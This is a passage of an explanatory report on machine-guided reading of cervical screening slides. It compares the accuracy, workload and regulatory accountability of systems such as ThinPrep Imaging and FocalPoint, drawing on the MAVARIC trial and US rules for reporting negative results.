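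Most of the change was in mild results. The odds of a borderline result rose by 35%, while high-grade results hardly changed. The same staff read slides from both groups, so differences between readers are unlikely to have caused the effect. In four of the six laboratories, staff tended to report more abnormalities when they knew the woman was HPV-positive, and this lasted throughout the pilot's first round. The effect was weaker in the other two.

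Studies disagree about how much knowing the HPV result influences the way readers judge slides. *HPV DNA testing in population-based cervical screening (VUSA-Screen study)* cites earlier work in which the influence was small. *Self-collection for primary HPV screening using dry swabs*, a more recent review, treats the influence as a bias that works in both directions, because readers also become more inclined to call slides from HPV-negative women normal.

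#### Would guided reading still miss more?

No trial seems to have compared guided and manual reading on HPV-positive slides alone. The trial protocol *Multicentric study of cervical cancer screening with human papillomavirus testing* describes earlier results with computer-scanned slides as promising for detecting advanced precancer in HPV-positive women. But such results do not show whether readers miss more when they view only the selected fields than when they search the whole slide.

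Readers who expect more abnormalities could reduce the loss of sensitivity that MAVARIC found, because the fields contained abnormal cells in most of its classified misses. A more suspicious reader might flag those cells, but would still miss cells outside the fields unless they searched the slide even when nothing in the fields prompted it. Location errors would therefore make up a larger share of the remaining misses, but Goyal and colleagues' rereading of negative slides from HPV-positive women suggests that interpretation errors would still predominate.

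In the English pilot, the first slide led to the detection of about 72% of the CIN2+ among HPV-positive women, or roughly 1,370 cases per 10,000 slides. If the 8% loss did carry over unchanged, about 110 of these cases would be missed, ten times the number per 10,000 slides in MAVARIC. Per 10,000 women screened, the loss would be about 13 cases, close to MAVARIC's 11. But the delay in finding them would usually be shorter, because the pilot retested HPV-positive women with negative slides after 12 months, whereas women with negative slides in MAVARIC waited three or five years.

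Rebolj and colleagues also found that triage detected 69% of CIN2+ on ThinPrep slides and 73% on SurePath slides. This compares slide types at different laboratories, so it does not show which company's field selection is better.

#### The time saving shrinks

When a third of the slides are abnormal, readers must search at least a third of them in full. They will also search some normal slides. In Hologic's timing study, 10% of the slides were abnormal and readers sent 22% to full review, which means that they searched about 13% of the normal ones. If they did the same with HPV-positive samples, the share sent to full review would be

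0.333 + 0.667 × 0.13 = 0.42.

Hologic's workload formulas then give the following averages, where 1 is the work of reading one slide manually:

| System | Ordinary screening, 22% full review | HPV-positive samples, 42% full review | Full-review share at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ThinPrep system | 0.72 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Compact version, slides scanned in advance | 0.87 | 1.07 | 35% |
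| Compact version, slides scanned one at a time | 1.07 | 1.27 | 15% |

If readers raised false alarms on 30% of normal slides, as Hologic's readers did in the study of 260 slides, 53% of the slides would need a full review. The original system would still save a little work, but the compact one would take more work than manual reading. If readers became more willing to mark doubtful cells, as the pilot suggests they might, even the original system could lose its advantage.

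The Integrated Imager comparison provides a rough check of the formula because half its slides were abnormal. Readers using the original system screened a median of 9.8 slides an hour, or 78 in eight hours. Manual readers in the first US trial averaged 68 to 80. The laboratories and conditions differed, but the formula predicts this similarity when half the slides need a full review.

Genius should slow down less as the share of abnormal cases rises, because the reader does not have to search the whole slide after finding an abnormal cell. In an internal study by Hologic, ten cytotechnologists took a median of 69 seconds on abnormal cases and 46 on normal ones. At those speeds, raising the abnormal share from a tenth to a third would add about five seconds to the average case.

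#### Ranking slides within an HPV-positive batch

FocalPoint's risk groups would also be less informative when many slides are abnormal. In a batch of 120 slides, the highest-risk group holds 24. If 40 of the 120 are abnormal, even a perfect ranking must put 16 of them in the second group. In ordinary screening, a batch of 120 would contain about seven abnormal slides, which would all fit in the first group.

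The No Further Review label depends on a large supply of low-risk slides. Welsh laboratories began using FocalPoint's slide ranking in October 2012 and manually checked only about 20% of the samples it identified as negative. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh programme, predicted that the label might become obsolete once HPV testing came first and the number of slides fell.

### Screening policy in 2026

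All four UK programmes now test for HPV first, and IBMS's *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026) predicts that vaccination and longer intervals between tests will reduce the number of slides further. The current debate in Britain is about replacing manual microscopy with digital systems such as Genius. The UK National Screening Committee has not recommended digital cytology for routine use, but Scotland has approved it in principle, provided validation shows it is no less accurate than current practice.

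The main argument for the change is that it saves staff time. IBMS cites a model of 479,125 English slides a year in which Genius cut reading and reporting time from 12.9 to 4.0 minutes per slide. The model compares Genius with manual microscopy and assumes they are equally accurate, so it is not evidence of how many abnormalities either would miss.

Australia switched to HPV-first screening in December 2017, so its large studies of guided reading cover a mix of slides that its laboratories no longer receive.

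Some women in the United States still have cytology as their first test, alone or with an HPV test, and according to the Dallas paper, image-guided reading is the current US standard. For these women, the trials in ordinary screening populations are still the more relevant evidence. After a positive HPV test, US laboratories can use cytology, but the FDA has also approved HPV typing tests and a dual stain that marks the proteins p16 and Ki-67 in the cells.

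Software can also read the dual stain. *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Wentzensen and colleagues in which an AI system detected 88.1% of CIN3+ among HPV-positive women. With this system, 41.9% of the women would have been referred to colposcopy, compared with 60.1% with conventional cytology. If laboratories adopt such systems, fewer HPV-positive women will depend on a reader's judgement of machine-selected fields.

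## Who has read a slide that is reported negative

A negative report applies to the whole slide, even when the reader has viewed only the selected fields. When a reader reports a ThinPrep slide negative from its 22 selected fields, no human has examined the other 98 or so, which make up about 82% of the sample. FocalPoint GS shows 10 fields, so about 92% goes unseen if a SurePath slide also has 120 fields.

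It is partly accurate to say that the machine assists and a person makes every diagnosis, and also partly accurate to say that the machine has read the slide and the person has checked its shortlist.

In England, the rapid review meant that a second person at least glanced over the whole slide. In the United States, most negative slides get no such check. If a laboratory sends 22% of slides to full review, as readers did in Hologic's timing study, and rescreens a random tenth of the others in full, nobody will have seen more than the selected fields on about 70 of every 100 slides.

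### Does the machine assist, or does it screen first?

The device's official purpose supports the first description. Cytyc defined the ThinPrep Imaging System as a device "to assist in primary cervical cancer screening", and its instructions leave the diagnosis to the cytotechnologist. But "assist" is a broad term that the FDA also uses for Genius, which shows the reader a gallery of cells instead of fields.

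The same labelling also supports the second description. Cytyc writes in its list of limitations that slides given "primary automated screening" require "manual rescreening of the selected fields of view". Hologic kept this wording in 2021 for the compact version and added that a pathologist may do the rescreening. In both passages, the machine screens the slide first and a person then rescreens the selected fields. Dr Henry, quoted in CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, likewise describes a full manual review as "something more than an automated review".

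The New York State Department of Health's *Crosswalk of adopted revisions to Cytopathology Standards* (2016) defines manual screening as a person evaluating the slide in a way that lets them see its entire viewable area. Cytyc calls looking at 22 fields manual, but it does not meet this stricter definition.

The first description works well for abnormal slides. A reader who reports an abnormality should have searched the whole slide, and in the United States a pathologist must then confirm the finding. It works less well for a negative slide, because the reader has not seen most of the sample.

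The second description overstates what the ThinPrep software does, because the software produces no result for the slide as a whole. FocalPoint comes closer to reading a slide because it ranks slides by risk and can mark the lowest-risk ones for filing.

### What the reader can vouch for

A negative result from the fields depends on two claims:

1. The cells in the selected fields are not abnormal.
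2. If the slide had abnormal cells, at least some of them would be in those fields.

The reader can vouch for the first claim, but the second depends on the algorithm, and the reader can check it only by looking outside the selected fields. A reader could judge all 22 fields correctly and still send out a wrong report. Nobody would have judged the remaining fields to be normal, because the software would only have ranked their contents below the cells it selected.

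The evidence for the second claim comes from studies of other slides and is fairly good for high-grade disease. In most of the MAVARIC misses that reviewers could classify, the selected fields contained the abnormal cells, so the error was more often in the reading than in the field selection. The second claim has less support for a yeast infection or a shortage of cells, because the software does not select fields for either.

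### How much a negative result tells a woman

Most negative reports would be correct even if nobody had looked at the slide. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment submitted to a US advisory committee, points out that a truly negative slide stays negative however badly someone screens it. How much a negative result lowers the risk of disease is therefore a better test of a laboratory's screening than how often its negative reports are correct. Tables published by Kitchener and colleagues make it possible to calculate this reduction in risk for MAVARIC.

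| Slides in the double-read group | Number | With CIN2+ found | Per 1,000 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48,271 | 707 | 14.6 |
| Negative after guided reading and checks | 44,771 | 97 | 2.2 |
| Negative after manual reading and checks | 43,647 | 45 | 1.0 |
| Labelled No Further Review | 4,569 | 10 | 2.2 |

If the laboratory had reported every slide as negative without reading any, about 1 in 67 women with a negative result (1.5%) would have had CIN2+ that the trial detected. The figure was about 1 in 460 with guided reading and about 1 in 970 with manual reading. The true risks are higher because the trial rarely discovered disease that both readings had missed.

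Slides that FocalPoint labelled No Further Review, and would have filed unread, were about as likely to come from a woman with CIN2+ as slides that staff reported negative after guided reading. Reading the fields was still useful, because slides without that label had a much higher starting risk, about 19 cases per 1,000, and reading removed most of it.

### Filing slides unread

A laboratory may file up to 25% of FocalPoint slides as negative under the No Further Review label without anyone reading them, so the result depends on the machine alone.

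In MAVARIC, 22% of the FocalPoint slides got the label. Staff still gave them a rapid review, and other screeners read them manually in the normal way. Those manual readings are the main reason the researchers could tell what would have been missed if the slides had been filed unread. The final manual results were negative for 4,360 slides, inadequate for 110, low-grade for 95 and high-grade for 4.

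The labelled slides included 10 (3.1%) of the 321 CIN2+ cases found among the ranked slides. Six were CIN2, two were CIN3, one was a glandular precancer or cancer, and one was an early invasive cancer. The same number of slides chosen at random would have included about 70 cases.

Most of the ten cases came from women who were not attending for routine screening. Among routine samples, the label covered 3,740 slides and only 2 of 222 cases (0.9%). Kitchener and colleagues note that the FDA recommends using the label only for routine samples. These numbers are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of cases covered is wide, at about 1.5% to 5.7% for all samples and 0.1% to 3.2% for routine ones.

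The researchers also could not retrieve the rankings for 2,522 slides, about 11% of those that went through FocalPoint. By their case counts, these slides included 45 cases of CIN2+. If the label was as rare among these cases as among the others, one or two would have had it. The overall share of missed cases would reach 5% only if about eight had it.

Studies of the earlier AutoPap machine, which Kitchener and colleagues summarise, also favour the label, though all three used conventional smears:

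- Stevens and colleagues found that 975 of 986 slides with the label (98.9%) were normal.
- Bulgaresi and colleagues had staff quickly review 24,503 slides with the label. They found 31 with changes that might indicate precancer. The researchers estimated that 99.99% of women with the label had no significant disease, but only about half of the women asked to have a repeat smear did so.
- Troni and colleagues compared women whose earlier negative result came from AutoPap screening with women whose result came from manual reading. Of 33,646 women, 30,658 returned for another test, and the rate of CIN2+ did not differ significantly between the groups. The AutoPap group included slides that people had read as well as unread ones, so this was not a test of the label alone.

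### Why the trial team trusted this step but not guided reading

Kitchener and colleagues called the No Further Review label "very reliable" and, in the same summary, advised against introducing guided reading. The two judgements are compatible because they concern different tasks. For the label to be safe, the machine only has to identify a group of slides with very little disease. In guided reading, it has to find the right places on slides that contain disease, and a person then has to recognise the abnormal cells.

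In the trial's routine FocalPoint samples, guided reading missed 31 cases of CIN2+ that manual reading found and found 11 that manual reading missed, a net loss of 20. Only two cases in these samples were on slides known to have the No Further Review label, so most of the net loss probably arose on slides where a person had looked at selected fields.

The researchers suggested using the label on its own, with the machine setting aside the lowest-risk slides and people reading all the others in full. The laboratory would not need the guided microscopes, and it would be clear who had read each slide. The trial had no separate arm for this arrangement, so its expected performance comes from rearranging the results of the existing readings.

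#### What a human reading adds

People add much less by reading slides labelled No Further Review than by reading the others. There was one case of CIN2+ for every 457 FocalPoint slides in the No Further Review group, compared with one for every 52 outside it. Screeners recorded an average of 6.37 minutes per manual reading of SurePath slides. At that rate, first reading would take about 49 hours per case within the group and 5.6 hours per case outside it.

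Rapid review, a quick human check of the labelled slides, added almost nothing. It found none of the four most serious cases (CIN3 or worse). According to the trial's table, rapid review or a second run through the machine changed the result in one case of CIN2, but the accompanying text implies that it changed none.

The machine's reliability falls quickly beyond this group. If the laboratory had also left the two lowest-risk groups of the remaining slides unread, it would have avoided reading 54% of all the slides but missed 46 of the 321 cases (14%). Having a person read the whole slide is therefore still valuable for many slides that the machine rates as fairly low-risk.

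#### The financial case

The economic results are less favourable to the No Further Review label than the words "very reliable" suggest. Using the label for all samples saved about £2,500 for each case of CIN2+ missed, compared with about £5,000 for guided reading, although it missed fewer cases in total.

Restricting the label to routine samples would probably reverse that ranking. The label would then miss about one case for every 1,870 slides left unread, instead of one for every 457. If each unread slide saved the same amount of money, the saving would be roughly £10,000 per missed case. The trial team did not do this analysis, and the estimate depends on only two cases.

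### What US rules require of the human

US rules make people responsible for reading slides. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires each person who examines cytology slides to have specified qualifications. The federal cytology standard (eCFR) also requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions when they use a screening device. A laboratory using the ThinPrep Imaging System must therefore have a qualified person review the selected fields, as Cytyc's instructions require. Under the same rule, a laboratory could use No Further Review within the limits that BD sets.

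#### Who signs a negative report

A technical supervisor, normally a pathologist, must confirm and sign reports of abnormal results and reports of reactive or reparative changes, which are benign. Other negative reports do not need this signature.

Guided reading may reduce the number of slides that reach a pathologist under the rule on reactive changes. In the US trial of the ThinPrep system, manual readers recorded reactive changes 320 times and guided readers 216 times. Some slides had more than one such finding, so the difference suggests that up to about 100 fewer slides in 9,550 would have gone to a pathologist after guided reading. A pathologist might occasionally have found something more serious on those slides.

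#### Which negative slides get a second look

Laboratories must review at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists or their supervisors have interpreted as negative, including some from women at higher risk. They must finish this review before reporting the results. The standard does not specify whether the reviewer must search the whole slide or may look only at the selected fields. Only a search of the whole slide can correct a location error.

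Read literally, the 10% requirement may not include unread slides. The rule covers cases "interpreted by individuals", and no individual interprets a slide that the laboratory files under No Further Review.

When a woman has a new result of HSIL, adenocarcinoma or another cancer, the laboratory must also re-examine any negative slides it still has from the previous five years. If it finds an error that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor and correct the report. This review can reveal mistakes by the reader or the machine, but only after the disease has been detected, and the laboratory does not have to record which was responsible.

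The standard's performance measures also focus on people. Laboratories compare each reader's results with those of the whole laboratory and use errors found on review to set the reader's workload. A reader could have a miss counted against them even if the abnormal cells were not in the fields the machine selected. If every reader uses the same machine, comparing readers will not reveal a weakness in its selection.

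### Whether the report says how the slide was read

The federal cytology standard requires laboratories to describe results in words and explain any corrections, but it does not require them to tell the doctor how much of the slide a person examined.

The New York State Department of Health requires reports to name the screening device if the laboratory used one. A laboratory that reads slides only manually does not have to state its method.

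A report that names the device still leaves out the most relevant fact, which is whether the reader searched the whole slide. A woman might have a negative result because the reader saw 22 normal fields, or because the reader marked a doubtful cell, searched the whole slide and decided the cell was harmless. A doctor whose patient had bleeding or a history of precancer might want to know which had happened, since only in the first case would there be areas of the slide the reader had not examined.

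New York's 2005 guidance let laboratories give even less information about staff when reporting unread slides. If FocalPoint had labelled a slide No Further Review, the laboratory could issue a negative report that named the machine without identifying the technical staff who prepared or loaded the slide, or those who reviewed the machine's archived reports.

### Finding out what the reader saw

Guided reading can leave better evidence than manual reading for investigating a missed cancer. If the laboratory still has the slide and the stored field coordinates, an investigator can return to the same fields and check them for abnormal cells. Manual reading leaves no comparable record of what the reader looked at.

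This evidence can be lost, as happened with the SurePath slides that staff in Manchester signed out by mistake. The ThinPrep system also cannot image a slide again after a successful scan, according to Cytyc, so an investigator cannot rerun the selection to see whether it would choose different fields. Even with complete records, hindsight could bias the review.

Gagnon (2012), in a presentation on workload to the US advisory committee on laboratory standards, reported that federal inspectors had found problems with both FDA-approved systems by September 2010. The FDA (2016) describes inconsistencies in how laboratories had been counting guided slides, which led it to issue advice in July 2010. This part of the dispute was about how fast people could safely work, and it did not settle who is responsible when the abnormal cells lie outside the fields. The Massachusetts court case between the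 two manufacturers concerned patents and did not settle this either.

### Keeping the skill of reading a whole slide

Laboratories with guided systems still need people who can search a slide unaided, both to read slides the machines cannot and to check negative ones. The trial team's proposal for No Further Review would depend even more on this skill, because people would read all the remaining slides in full.

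The main trials could not show whether the skill fades. During most of MAVARIC, the screeners trained on the machines read slides both manually and with them, often on the same day, so they stayed in practice. They used one method at a time only for five to six weeks near the end, while the researchers measured workload. In the US trial of the ThinPrep system, readers did the manual reading first, so using the machine could not have affected it.

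Guided work gives readers some practice at searching whole slides, but mostly after they have already found a suspicious cell and know roughly what to look for. Suppose a reader handles 100 slides in a day, sends 22 to full review and manually reads another 3 that the machine could not process. Only those 3 require the reader to search a probably normal slide with no clue from the machine, whereas a reader who works entirely by hand searches every slide that way. English rapid reviews add more practice at covering the whole slide, but they are too fast for a thorough search.

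The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) requires laboratories to assess readers at least every three months during their first year with a device, and at least every six months after that. The revisions proposed in August 2026 would keep this schedule. The schedule should help identify readers who are struggling with the new equipment, but skills that fade from lack of use would probably decline later, when the checks are less frequent.

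The assessments also do not separately measure skill at searching a whole slide. Laboratories compare the reader's results with the pathologist's and with the laboratory's overall figures, and they re-examine 10% of the slides that the reader called negative. Someone who reads mostly selected fields could do well on all of these measures while becoming slower or less accurate at searching a whole slide. Researchers could test this directly by having two groups search the same slides by hand, including some with only a few abnormal cells, and comparing how many abnormal slides each group found. One group would have done mainly guided reading for several years, and the other would have continued to read manually.
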